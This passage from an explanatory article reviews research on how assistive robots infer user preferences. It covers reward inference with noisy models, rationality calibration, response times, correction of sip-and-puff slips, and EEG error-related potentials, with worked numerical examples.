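The smoothness condition behind their reassuring result rules out such spikes. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward weights, both for the real person and for the robot's model. Roughly, as a weight increases, an action can become more likely and then less likely, but it can't become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, and who shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. They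 also found a simple navigation task that breaks the condition. Where it holds:

expected squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2 / c) × mismatch

The mismatch is the average difference between how the person behaves and how the model predicts they would behave, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant c describes how sharply behaviour depends on the reward. The result also assumes that there is enough information to identify the true reward if the model is perfect.

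The researchers checked the pattern with ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell smoothly as the researchers changed their model of the player from near-perfect to one that imitated these people.

But the guarantee is weaker for people with a low β. Under the noisy-rational formula, c shrinks with the square of β when β is small, so the same mismatch allows a much larger error. In the example of Ines and Paul, suppose the wide path is always on the right, and the robot knows how reliable each of them is but not that both lean towards the left. The true difference between the paths is 1 unit for both people. After many answers, the robot will infer a difference of 0.75 for Ines but −1.5 for Paul, a strong preference for the wrong path. Its squared error is a hundred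 times as large for Paul as for Ines.

### Separating weak preferences from noisy answers

Ordinary comparisons reveal only the product of β and the reward difference, however many the person answers. Calibration separates the two by using a known reward, so only β has to be estimated. Ghosal and colleagues also scale every candidate reward function so that the squares of its four colour values add up to 1, which rules out people who care only slightly about every colour. This assumption is harmless when an experimenter assigns the points, but real users may differ in how much they care about where a mug goes.

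Another way to supply the missing information is to ask about one option at a time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study models for training chatbots that estimate both the average value of a response, r, and the spread of judgements about it, s. Comparisons can't separate these two either, so the researchers add two anchors, which are fixed thresholds such as "acceptable" and "good". If τ₁ and τ₂ are the values of the lower and higher thresholds, then:

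s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

The system computes z₁ and z₂ by converting the share of judgements that place the response above each threshold into standard deviations on a normal curve.

Suppose Amir and Lena both pick the wide path over the close path 64% of the time. We then repeatedly ask each of them whether the wide path is acceptable (a value of at least 0) and whether it is good (a value of at least 1).

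| | Picks wide over close | Calls wide "acceptable" | Calls wide "good" | Value of wide (r) | Spread (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 64% | 69% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Lena | 64% | 69% | 7% | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The close path is worth 0 to both people, with the same spread as the wide one. The comparison can't distinguish the two people, but the second anchor shows that Amir cares more and answers less consistently.

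In tests on chatbot data, models trained with anchors on about 8,000 comparisons chose the better response in 78% to 82% of cases on a standard benchmark, against 73% for the same kind of model trained without them. Halving the anchor data made little difference on that benchmark. However, the anchor labels came from other AI systems, so part of the gain may come from what those systems had already learned about good answers. The spread also described disagreement about each response, not each person's reliability. The method would work for individual users only if "good" meant the same thing to everyone. Otherwise, a generous judge would look like someone with stronger preferences.

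### Calibrating someone who tires

In the simulations, the robot used 20 calibration responses to interpret five real ones. Someone who tires after five answers could not complete that calibration, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits the effort of answering. Calibration also requires people to adopt someone else's goal. If they misunderstand it, the robot will underestimate how reliable they are.

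Designers can at least choose more informative calibration questions. If the two paths differ by 1 unit, 20 answers from Paul will typically give an estimate of β that is off by 0.45, which is useless when the true value is 0.2. If the paths differ by 10 units, the typical error falls to 0.07, because he picks the better path 88% of the time and the robot can estimate how his accuracy depends on the difference between the paths. Very easy questions would be a poor test for Ines, though, because she would get them all right.

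A robot can also skip the separate calibration and estimate β along with the preference, as Ghosal and colleagues suggest. Suppose it considers a β of 2 and a β of 0.2 equally likely, and asks the same question three times. Three answers in favour of the wide path raise its probability that the person wants that path from 50% to 90%. If the answers split two to one, it reaches only 65%, whereas a robot that assumed a β of 2 would reach 88%. Inconsistency has made the robot more cautious without costing the user any extra answers. This works only because both candidate preferences are 1 unit strong. If the robot also allowed for weak preferences, the split might mean that the person hardly cares. (With many raters, a system can compare their answers to estimate everyone's reliability at once, but someone using a robot arm at home may be the only source of data.)

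All these methods treat β as fixed, and the study with seven people didn't test whether it changed over time. If a person's β is 2 when they calibrate the robot in the morning but 0.2 by evening, the robot will give far too much weight to their evening answers. If they calibrate in the evening instead, it will give too little weight to their morning answers, which is safer unless the person's wishes are unusual. The robot could include a few questions with known answers in each session and give older results less weight, but each of these questions would take the place of one about what the person wants.

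### Response time as a clue to preference strength

A robot can record response times without asking for extra answers. People often decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times could help the robot distinguish a weak preference from a noisy answer. But someone who needs eight seconds to operate a switch will look undecided compared with someone who taps a screen in two seconds, even if their preferences are equally strong.

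*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each person's answers from fastest to slowest, so it compares people only with themselves. It then trains a reward model to predict each person's choices and to give larger reward differences to the comparisons they answered faster. Only the order matters, so adding the same number of seconds to all of a person's response times, or doubling them all, has no effect.

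In a simulation with no random noise in choices or response times, the researchers divided 50 comparisons among five groups with different response speeds. A model that ignored response times predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly. Using times within each group raised this to 82.1%, but ranking everyone's times together, which treats slow people as undecided, lowered it to 73.3%. The main text describes the pooled version as slightly better than ignoring time, but in the detailed results its accuracy was below that baseline for all three kinds of simulated data.

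Real response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on data from 227 crowdworkers who had compared chatbot answers. Even with the times grouped by person, the model scored 47.2% on a benchmark, against 52.6% for a model that ignored time and 47.7% for one that ranked the comparisons at random. Within each person's answers, speed barely correlated with agreement among raters, which the researchers used as a stand-in for preference strength. They suggest that the recorded times were misleading because they included other work, such as writing justifications.

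Grouping by person also can't remove delays that vary within one person's answers. Suppose someone takes 8 seconds to express a clear preference at the start of a session and 10 seconds to express a slight one. An hour later, fatigue adds 4 seconds to each answer. The method will rank the slight early preference, at 10 seconds, as stronger than the clear late one, at 12. A scanning display causes a similar problem if it always highlights option A before option B, because choosing B takes longer however much the person wants it. The simulations didn't cover either case because they kept each group's speed constant.

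Kaufmann and colleagues note that designers can also group answers by labelling session, and the same approach could separate choices of A from choices of B. But dividing answers into smaller groups requires more data. Someone who gives five answers a day might have only one or two in each group. A single answer in a group can't be ranked against anything, so the method uses only the choice, not the time.

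## Telling slips from intentions when a robot is steered by sip-and-puff

A rationality coefficient measures how reliably a person answers, but not which mistakes they make. With a sip-and-puff switch, the mistakes follow a pattern. For example, someone may mean to puff softly but puff too hard, so the robot changes mode instead of moving. With a model of which breaths a particular user tends to mix up, the robot can estimate which one they meant. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, by Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, applies this idea to shared control, where a person and an automatic system steer a device together. The user's commands go straight to the robot unless the system estimates that one was very likely a slip.

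### Small slips with large effects

On a robot arm, soft puffs and sips typically move the hand in opposite directions, and hard ones switch to another mode. *Interface-Aware Trajectory Reconstruction of Limited Demonstrations for Robot Learning* (Barsoum, Nejati Javaremi and colleagues, 2026) describes seven modes, six for moving and turning the hand and one for opening and closing the gripper. Users often have to step through several modes to reach the one they want. After an accidental hard puff, the next soft one might tilt the hand instead of raising it.

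Choosing modes is slow even without slips. *Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface* compared two ways of choosing them with eight healthy participants. In the more common interface, the modes scroll past on a screen and the user puffs when the right one lights up. The alternative gives each mode its own sequence of short and long breaths. These sequences cut completion times by 30% to 42% on three household tasks, although the time the robot spent moving did not differ detectably. With the scrolling interface, participants lost the extra time waiting for the right mode to light up, or missing it and waiting again.

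The difficulty seems to come more from how the device maps commands to movements than from the breathing itself. Before their main experiment, Gopinath and his colleagues ran a pilot in which people used a joystick, a head array and a sip-and-puff switch to play two computer games, one about following a path and the other about responding to prompts. When the researchers gave the joystick and head array the same restricted mapping as the sip-and-puff switch, people used all three devices in much the same way, and they did worse with the joystick and head array than before. A robot that treats every clumsy movement as a breath-control error may therefore be wrong about the cause.

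### From the intended action to the measured breath

Most shared-control systems take the command they measure as the command the user meant. The model in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* separates three things:

- the action the user wants, such as switching mode or moving forwards (a)
- the breath the user intends to produce (i)
- the breath the device measures (m)

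Errors can enter at two points. The user may misremember which breath produces which action, especially when tired or stressed, or may remember correctly and still produce the wrong breath. The researchers measured each kind of error separately for every user. In one test, participants saw a picture of an action and had five seconds to choose the matching breath. In the other, they saw an instruction such as "Soft Puff" and had five seconds to produce it. The results give two probability distributions, P(i | a) and P(m | i), which the system combines with a prior:

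P(a | m) = P(a) × Σ P(m | i) P(i | a) / P(m)

The sum runs over the four breaths the user could have intended. P(a) is the probability that the user would want action a, given where the robot is and what the user is trying to do. As before, the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

The system finds the most probable action and looks up the breath that should produce it. If that breath matches the measured one, the command goes through. If it doesn't, the system calculates the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. It intervenes only if the entropy is below a set threshold, and otherwise lets the user's command through unchanged.

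### When the prior outweighs the signal

Suppose Marek switches mode with a hard puff and moves the robot with a soft one, and he never forgets which is which. His puff registers as hard 90% of the time when he intends a hard one and 30% of the time when he intends a soft one.

If mode switches make up 20% of the actions he intends, then 100 actions include 20 switches, of which 18 register as hard puffs. The other 80 are movements, and 24 of those register as hard puffs too. So when the device measures a hard puff, the probability that Marek meant it is 18 out of 42, or 43%. (If he also chose the wrong breath 5% of the time, this would fall to 40%.)

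Now suppose the system expects only 5% of his actions to be mode switches. The same calculation gives 4.5 out of 33, or 14%.

With two possible actions, entropy runs from 0 to 1. The group later used a threshold of 0.9 on a real robot arm. At 43%, the entropy is 0.99, so Marek's hard puff goes through even though the system rates a slip as slightly more likely. At 14%, the entropy is 0.57, and the system overrides him. If its expectation stayed at 5%, it would override every hard puff, and Marek could never change mode.

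A hard reading triples the odds that Marek wants to switch, because 90% of his intended hard puffs register as hard, but so do 30% of his intended soft ones. With a 5% prior, tripling the odds raises the probability to only about 14%, so his command doesn't go through. Joan has better breath control, and only 3% of her intended soft puffs register as hard. For her, a hard reading multiplies the odds by 30, which raises the probability from 5% to 61%, and her command goes through. The same prior therefore blocks unexpected commands from Marek but not from Joan.

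Repeating the command doesn't help him, because the system interprets each one separately. If it combined consecutive readings, the probability that he wanted to switch would rise to 32% after a second hard puff and 59% after a third. These figures assume that his slips are independent, but saliva in the straw could cause several in a row.

In the actual system, the prior changes as the robot moves. If the robot reaches a corner where the system gives Marek a 95% chance of switching mode, a soft reading has a 73% chance of being a hard puff that came out too weak. The entropy is 0.84, so the system can switch mode for him. This helps if he wants to turn, but not if he means to carry on past the corner.

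### Blocking slips or correcting them

In the main experiment, ten people each used a sip-and-puff switch to steer a simulated robot that could move in two directions and rotate. They had to follow a set path to a goal within 50 seconds, turning the robot at one of the corners. The researchers asked them to be quick and to use as few mode switches as possible. Each person completed 36 trials. They had no help in a third of the trials. In another third, the system blocked suspected slips, and in the rest it replaced them with its estimate of the command the user had meant.

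| | No help | Blocking | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per trial | In between | Longest | Shortest |
| Mode switches in successful trials | Up to about 15 | 5 | 5 |

With correction, people also finished a significantly larger share of trials in time, and the robot ended closer to the goal. They reported a significantly lower workload in a questionnaire.

Blocking slowed people down because a wrong command no longer had any effect. The robot had three modes arranged in a ring, so switching twice in one direction had the same effect as switching once in the other. Without help, someone who kept switching the wrong way would soon reach the right mode by accident. With blocking, they stayed in the same mode until they produced the correct breath, and the 2020 preprint of the study suggests that working out which breath was correct took extra time. People still rated blocking as easier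 and more efficient than no help, but they strongly preferred correcting.

The researchers suggest that blocking could help someone learn to operate the switch, because only the right command works. They suggest correcting would suit situations where finishing the task matters most, such as crossing a street in a powered wheelchair.

Blocking a command and correcting it also differ in what happens when the system is wrong. If it blocks a deliberate command, the robot stays still and the user can see that something is wrong. If it corrects a deliberate mode switch into a movement, the robot moves when the user didn't ask it to. According to the preprint, correcting reduces the user's burden without their awareness. That is convenient when the correction is right, but a user who meant the original command could have no idea why the robot did something else.

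### Why a known path makes the test easy

In this experiment the system had the best path, which it would rarely have in a home, so it could block or replace any mode switch that came at the wrong point. The perfect count of five switches is largely due to this design and is weak evidence that the system inferred what people wanted. In the extreme case where the prior gives one action a probability of 100%, the formula returns that action whatever the user does with the straw, and the user controls only when the robot takes the next step.

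There is usually no single best path across a kitchen. Someone might take the long way round to keep a full cup in sight, or change their mind halfway. Participants in the study had no reason to do either, since they had agreed to follow the path with as few switches as possible. The results therefore show that the system can help people who are trying to do what it expects, but not how often it would override someone who wanted something else.

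It is also unclear how far the results apply to disabled users, because neither version of the paper states whether any of the ten participants had a motor impairment. All of them had to reach a minimum proficiency before the main trials. This probably helped the system, which can infer little about the intentions of someone who doesn't know the controls, even if every breath registers perfectly. In the researchers' simulations, the benefit of both kinds of help shrank when the simulated user was worse at remembering which breath did what.

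### Helping without knowing the goal

The group has since tried to do without a known path. In *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall, 2024), the system isn't given the user's goal. It predicts where each command would take the robot's hand and lets the command through unless the hand would hit a known object. In that case, it treats the command as a slip and estimates what the user meant.

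The system starts by giving the unsafe action a probability of zero and every other action an equal probability. It then adjusts these probabilities using the timing of the user's commands. If the new command came soon after the last one, or the last one was a movement, the user is more likely to be repeating the previous action. After a long pause, that becomes less likely. If confidence in the final estimate is high enough, the system issues the corrected command. Otherwise, it blocks the original.

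Two people with spinal cord injuries in the neck used this system to move a cup from a shelf to a table with a real robot arm. One was a 40-year-old woman who had driven a powered wheelchair with a joystick for 20 years. The other was a 58-year-old man who didn't use a powered wheelchair but enjoyed video games. Each made two attempts with help and two without.

| | Attempts completed | Collisions | Mode switches | Time (seconds) | Workload score |
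|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, no help | 2 of 2 | 0 and 2 | 34 and 49 | 119 and 167 | 52.3 |
| Woman, with help | 2 of 2 | 0 and 0 | 33 and 61 | 124 and 149 | 49.5 |
| Man, no help | 1 of 2 | 5 and 6 | 135 and 126 | 455 and 528 | 8.8 |
| Man, with help | 1 of 2 | 0 and 0 | 171 and 206 | 350 and 351 | 8.6 |

The clearest benefit was safety, since neither person had a collision while the system was on. The man's attempts were also about 30% shorter, though two attempts per condition are too few to rule out practice or luck. Neither person completed more attempts with the system on than off, and workload hardly changed.

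Mode switches increased, which the researchers hadn't expected. They could not tell whether the system had made useful corrections or had guessed wrong and left people to undo its mistakes. Both participants found the robot obstructive, which the researchers attribute to its cautious safety rules and to people not fully understanding what the system was doing. Those rules also rest on a strong assumption about what people want. Someone who uses the robot's hand to push a box aside intends the contact, but the system would treat it as a slip.

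The tests for measuring each person's errors also caused trouble. The woman's training went smoothly, but the test of whether she knew the controls confused her. She had to identify which breath would produce a given movement of the robot, which is a different task from steering. The resulting model of her was noisy, even though she went on to complete every attempt. It probably understated how well she could operate the arm, much as calibration with assigned preferences can underestimate people who misunderstand the assignment. The researchers recommend collecting this data while people are steering the robot.

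### Getting a clearer signal

Another option is to infer the intended command from how the sip-and-puff signal changes over time. Loke and Argall (2025) trained a neural network to do this in *Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance*. The network doesn't need to know the user's goal or what is around the robot. They chose a type of network that can learn from small amounts of data, which is useful when each recording takes the user effort. In a study with people with spinal cord injuries, the method reduced collisions, and participants found it easier and more intuitive than the alternatives they tried.

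If the network could recognise nearly all of Marek's soft puffs that currently register as hard, a hard reading would be strong evidence that he wanted to switch, as it is for Joan. He could then do something unexpected without the robot overriding him, which a better prior can't make possible.

The system can also switch control modes so that the user's next command is more informative. *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, 2022) gives an example with two possible targets that differ only in their left-right position. Moving the robot's hand up or down reveals nothing about which target the user wants, but if the system switches to left-right mode, the user's next movement will indicate one. This is similar to choosing a good comparison question, except that the user answers by steering. The drawback is that some people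 may want to choose the mode themselves.

### When the user wants what the device forces on them

The limits of a sip-and-puff switch also affect what a robot learns from demonstrations. Suppose Marek teaches the arm to carry a mug by moving it straight back from a laptop and then sideways. The switch doesn't let him move the arm diagonally, so the right angle in his demonstration is no evidence that he likes right angles.

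Barsoum and colleagues designed an algorithm that takes this into account. It splits a demonstration wherever the user changed mode and discards any piece shorter than about a second, on the assumption that the user selected that mode by accident. It then merges neighbouring pieces by stretching the shorter one to match the longer one's duration and performing both movements at once, so Marek's two straight lines become a diagonal. The algorithm leaves a piece alone if the robot came close to an obstacle or was opening or closing its gripper, because the order of movements may matter there.

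The researchers tested this on two robot arms and six everyday tasks, using demonstrations given through a sip-and-puff switch and a two-axis joystick. The merged paths were faster and more efficient than the originals, and robots trained on them performed better.

The algorithm interprets the same path differently depending on the device. With the joystick, Marek could have moved the mug backwards and sideways together, so the algorithm would conclude that he had chosen to do one after the other and would keep the right angle. This is sensible given what each device allows, but a sip-and-puff user can't demonstrate a preference for the right angle. If Marek wants the mug well clear of the laptop before it moves sideways, the robot will still take the diagonal, unless his path came close enough to an obstacle to trigger the exception. The algorithm would also remove a deliberate adjustment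 lasting half a second.

Barsoum and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't yet handle preferences that coincide with the limits of the device. Marek's demonstration is compatible with both the diagonal path and the right-angled one, so the robot should be uncertain about which he prefers, but it assumes he wants the faster one. It could show him both and ask him to choose, which he could do with a single puff or sip.

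## Reading disapproval from brain signals

Some people cannot produce even one reliable puff, so researchers have looked for feedback that needs no movement. One candidate is the error-related potential (ErrP), a brief change in the brain's electrical activity after a person notices their own mistake or a machine's. Electrodes on the scalp can record it in an electroencephalogram (EEG). It is usually a dip in voltage followed by a rise, strongest along the midline of the head, towards the front. In *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials*, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues (2020) recorded eight able-bodied people steering a robot arm that sometimes stopped and lifted unexpectedly. On average, the dip came 0.18 seconds after the robot went wrong, and the rise at 0.33 seconds.

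An error-related potential (ErrP) is involuntary, so the person doesn't have to press anything, answer a question or concentrate on sending a command. In principle, someone with no usable movement could teach a robot just by watching it.

### Learning how widely to pass a glass

In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021) used ErrPs to teach a robot arm how much room to leave around a wine glass. The arm could already avoid obstacles. Its path depended on two settings, the safety margin and how strongly the arm reacted to the glass. The best values are partly a matter of taste, because a pass that seems efficient to one person may alarm another.

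Thirteen able-bodied people aged 20 to 34 took part. In a 40-minute calibration session, each person watched about 400 movements while the robot picked its settings at random. They pushed a joystick to start the arm and let go to make it swerve away if they thought it might hit the glass. They let go in about a quarter of the movements.

The researchers used the moment of release to estimate when the person had noticed a problem. For each participant, they trained a decoder to distinguish the half-second of EEG after a release from a half-second during a movement the person had let continue. The decoder estimates P(ErrP), the probability that a new stretch of EEG contains an ErrP.

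The robot then made three or five passes with random settings. These passes served as the demonstrations, so the robot supplied the behaviour and the person supplied only a reaction to it. Each pass received a weight:

w = 1 − P(ErrP)

A pass with a P(ErrP) of 0.1 therefore counts nine times as much as one with a P(ErrP) of 0.9. The robot looks for the reward function that maximises

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

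where L₁ measures how well a candidate reward function explains the first pass (it is a log-likelihood), and so on. The candidates combine three bell-shaped curves of different widths, all centred on the glass. The result is a ring of high reward around the glass, close to the passes with the largest weights. The robot then searches for the two settings whose path best fits this ring. The whole calculation took about 13 seconds with three passes and 32 seconds with five.

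In the first experiment, eight people corrected 60 of the 224 passes with random settings (27%), but only 9 of the 336 passes after the robot had started learning (3%). Three demonstrations worked as well as five. In the second experiment, five people had the robot pick up objects and place them among several obstacles, and corrections fell from 21% to 7.5%. The learned paths also differed between people. One participant's robot passed closer to the glass than another's, as their earlier behaviour would suggest.

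The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because some of the random settings let the arm hit the glass. A robot that always kept well clear of the glass might also have needed few corrections. The researchers would have had to compare the personalised path with a sensible default to show that personalising it helps.

The decoder was right 83% of the time in time-locked decoding, where the researchers told it the moment the person had let go of the joystick. Accuracy fell to 70% in continuous decoding, where the decoder had to search the whole movement for an ErrP. A robot at home would need continuous decoding, since nobody would be there to mark the moment of each mistake. Accuracy also varied between people, and those with lower continuous accuracy tended to correct the robot more often (correlation −0.66). Batzianoulis and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate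 weights. With 13 participants the estimate is rough, but it suggests that the robot suited people less well when their signals were harder to read.

A control experiment tested whether the decoder was detecting the hand movement that released the joystick rather than disapproval. Participants either used the joystick as before or watched while an operator held it and never let go, even when the arm hit the obstacle. The brain responses to unwanted movements were similar in both conditions, with a correlation of 0.87.

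This is good evidence that the signal doesn't depend on a joystick, although training the decoder did. Someone who can't release a joystick would need another way to show when they noticed a problem, or a decoder trained on other people or on staged mistakes.

### When silence counts as approval

Suppose Vera, who is paralysed, wants plenty of room around her glass. The robot passes it at distances of 2, 4 and 18 centimetres, and the first two passes alarm her. If the decoder works well, it might give P(ErrP) values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which make the weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. If, for simplicity, the robot adopts the weighted average of the three distances instead of fitting a reward function, it will then pass the glass at about 15 centimetres.

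Now suppose that Vera's EEG contains no clear ErrP, so the decoder gives 0.1 every time. All three weights are then 0.9, and the robot passes at 8 centimetres, which is just the average of its own random movements, but it treats this distance as Vera's preference. It would choose the same distance if the decoder gave 0.5 or 0.8 every time, because equal weights cancel out, as they also do in the sum that the real algorithm maximises.

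This error is systematic, so more passes would not remove it. Per-person calibration would reveal it, because the decoder would do no better than chance on Vera's own data. The robot could then keep its prior and ask her another way.

### Evidence from people with disabilities

Vera's case would matter little if nearly everyone produced a clear ErrP. *Differences in Characteristics of Error-Related Potentials* (Keyl, Schneiders et al., 2019) compared 11 people who had spinal cord injuries to 11 able-bodied people of the same sex and similar age. Participants moved a joystick with their shoulder, and a screen then showed whether the right movement had registered. The researchers averaged the voltage after error messages over two short periods, one around the dip and one around the rise.

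| | Able-bodied | Spinal cord injury |
|---|---|---|
| Dip, towards the front of the head | −1.55 µV | −0.27 µV |
| Rise, towards the front of the head | 2.79 µV | 1.29 µV |
| Dip, top of the head | −1.03 µV | 0.11 µV |
| Rise, top of the head | 2.12 µV | 0.81 µV |

All four differences between the groups were statistically significant. In the injured group, the voltage during the dip did not differ significantly between error messages and messages that the movement was correct, but the rise still differed between the two.

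Medication may also be part of the explanation. Nine of the 11 injured participants took drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as those for spasticity or pain. Keyl and colleagues found no difference between them and the two who took none, but two people are too few to rule out an effect. The study didn't test whether a computer could detect individual ErrPs.

Lopes-Dias and colleagues tested this with eight people who had spinal cord injuries and eight able-bodied controls. The average ErrP was again smaller in the injured group, but only four of the eight lacked a clear ErrP. The other four had signals comparable to those of the controls. The researchers therefore suspect that the smaller average reflects differences among the injured participants, and they mention depression, anxiety and medication as possible influences that future studies should record.

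ErrPs might work well for some people with spinal cord injuries and fail completely for others, and the group average wouldn't show which people they work for. For a designer, this is quite different from a signal that is slightly weaker in everyone.

The decoder in this experiment was trained on data from 15 able-bodied people in an earlier study. The researchers adjusted only its threshold for each new person, which took three short rounds of trials. It detected errors better than chance in four of the eight injured participants and seven of the eight controls. It worked for everyone with a clear ErrP, so a decoder trained on able-bodied people can work for a disabled person. However, when the researchers later trained a decoder on each person's own data, it still performed at chance for two injured participants and one control, so more personal data may not help people like them.

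Results from other conditions look better. In *Single-Trial Classification of Error-Related Potentials in People with Motor Disabilities*, Usama, Niazi and colleagues (2022) tested ten people with cerebral palsy, eight with an amputation and 25 who had had a stroke. Participants attempted or imagined hand and foot movements, and a screen then showed a tick or a cross. They believed a BCI was judging their attempts, but the computer showed a cross 30% of the time whatever they did. A neural network distinguished brain responses to ticks from those to crosses with an average accuracy of 84% for cerebral palsy, 87% for amputation and 85% for stroke, compared with about 50% for guessing.

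Keyl and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a brain-controlled typing system. Using ErrPs to correct errors improved the performance of six people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis or muscular dystrophy, who did only slightly worse than 17 able-bodied people.

Usama and colleagues obtained their figures offline, by running the decoder on stored recordings after the experiment, and they acknowledge that live results may be worse. They discarded noisy recordings, on average 59 to 72 of each person's 300 or 400, whereas a robot can't ask its user to repeat a moment of disapproval. The computer also knew exactly when each tick or cross had appeared. The same type of network had previously transferred poorly between people and between days, so a user might have to calibrate it before every session. The experiment took between 100 and 180 minutes.

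These studies don't establish how often disability makes ErrPs harder to detect. The study by Usama and colleagues had no able-bodied control group, and the two studies of spinal cord injury included only 19 injured people in total, all of whom could move a shoulder or an arm well enough to do the task. People with no usable movement, who have the most to gain from this kind of feedback, are largely missing from the evidence.

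### Why most alarms could be false

Accuracy can be misleading when mistakes are rare. In Batzianoulis and colleagues' first experiment, about 15% of the robot's movements during learning counted as errors. If accuracy weights every movement equally, a decoder that never reported an error would have scored about 85%.

Sensitivity (the share of real errors that the decoder detects) and specificity (the share of correct movements that it does not flag as errors) are more informative. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, measured both in 15 able-bodied people who steered a robot arm by moving their hand. Continuous decoding during the task had an average sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 86.8%.

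The researchers made the robot fail in 30% of trials. A useful robot should fail less often, so suppose that 10% of its movements are wrong. In 1,000 movements:

- 100 are wrong, and the decoder detects 70 of them.
- 900 are right, and the decoder raises a false alarm for 13.2% of them, or about 119.

Only 70 of the 189 alarms (37%) are correct, whereas 69% would be correct at the experiment's error rate of 30%. The decoder is the same, but there are fewer real errors to detect. As a robot learns from ErrPs and makes fewer errors, the feedback it receives therefore becomes less reliable.

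The same calculation for the 2020 study, again with 10% of movements wrong, shows how much worse this could be for people with spinal cord injuries.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that are correct | Movements without an alarm that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied, own decoder (2019) | 70.0% | 86.8% | 37% | 3.7% |
| Able-bodied, shared decoder (2020) | 56.4% | 77.9% | 22% | 5.9% |
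| Spinal cord injury, shared decoder (2020) | 46.9% | 71.9% | 16% | 7.6% |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the 2019 study also counted detections that came longer after the error. The last row averages people with clear ErrPs and people without them, so it probably describes neither group well.

For the injured group, an alarm raises the probability of an error only from 10% to 16%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it only to 7.6%. The prior affects the estimate more than the signal does, as it did for Marek's hard puffs. It can help for the robot to follow the same path several times and combine the results. If false alarms are independent of each other, two alarms in a row make it 76% likely that the path is wrong for someone with the 2019 figures. For someone with the injured group's average figures, it takes five alarms in a row to bring the probability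 above 50%.

Long movements make false alarms more likely. Correct trials in the 2019 study lasted about two seconds. If an error-free ten-second robot movement is equivalent to five such trials in a row, there is about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm.

The robot didn't react to false alarms in either study, so participants never experienced them. Lopes-Dias and colleagues chose this partly to keep the experiment running smoothly. They warn that people who saw many false alarms might lose interest or stop treating errors as meaningful, which could change their ErrPs.

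Disapproval is hard to read from brain signals partly because the time of an error can be unknown. *Feel Your Reach* (Müller-Putz, Kobler and colleagues, 2022) reviews an experiment in which 15 able-bodied people moved a cursor with a joystick. Time-locked decoding had a sensitivity of 81.8% and a specificity of 96.4%, but these fell to 64.5% and 84.0% when the decoder had to search continuously. If 10% of movements were wrong, 72% of alarms would be correct with time-locked decoding and 31% with continuous decoding. A robot that moved in distinct steps and checked for an ErrP after each one could avoid some of this loss, but it would move less smoothly.

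### Noticing an error is different from disliking an outcome

An ErrP occurs when something doesn't match what a person expected, so even a perfect ErrP detector would sometimes misjudge preferences. Someone may dislike a path the robot has taken every day for a month without being surprised by it. They may also be startled by an unfamiliar path they would come to prefer.

In the wine-glass experiment, people let go of the joystick when they feared a collision. This gave the decoder many examples of reactions to paths that were too close, but none to paths that were too wide. A user who can't reach far and wants a mug to pass close by may find a wide path frustrating without seeing it as a mistake. The robot would then have good evidence for moving away from people but very little for moving closer.

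Usama and colleagues suggest that a motor impairment might weaken ErrPs if it leads people to expect failure, although they didn't test this. If they are right, someone who has put up with unreliable equipment for years could seem more satisfied with a bad robot than a new user would.

ErrPs may also fail to show what went wrong. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes an experiment with two versions of a cursor task, one of which made the cursor jitter. The researchers could distinguish errors from correct movements in both versions, but not the errors in one version from those in the other. A robot carrying coffee might detect an ErrP but be unable to determine whether the problem was its speed, its height or the angle of the mug. Batzianoulis and colleagues avoided most of this ambiguity by letting the robot learn only two settings,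 and they expect adding more would require far more examples.

The strength of the signal also depends on the user's state of mind. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews one study in which mental arithmetic made ErrPs smaller and another in which boredom did. With a weight of 1 − P(ErrP), a distracted user will appear to approve of more of the robot's actions.

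### Training robots on recorded ErrPs

Recent work uses ErrPs in reinforcement learning, where a robot tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. The arm received a reward of 1 − P(ErrP), in addition to rewards for success and penalties for collisions.

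Late in training, the robot that received the ErrP-based reward succeeded in 39% of attempts, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. A robot that received detailed rewards designed by hand succeeded in 54% (± 45 points), and one that received only the basic rewards and penalties never succeeded. The ErrP-based reward helped, but the results varied so much that the average is a poor predictor of how well the method would work for any one person.

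For this training, the researchers replayed EEG recordings from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier study, so the recordings can't contain anyone's opinion of the simulated arm's path. The simulation needs a rule for matching the recorded reactions to new movements, and that rule determines what counts as an error. The researchers also scored the robot's path against a predefined expert path, not the preferences of the 12 people. The study therefore shows that a robot can learn from noisy feedback of this kind, but not that it can learn what a particular person wants.

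A follow-up used the same recordings and a longer training period. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, changed the formula to

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − P(ErrP))

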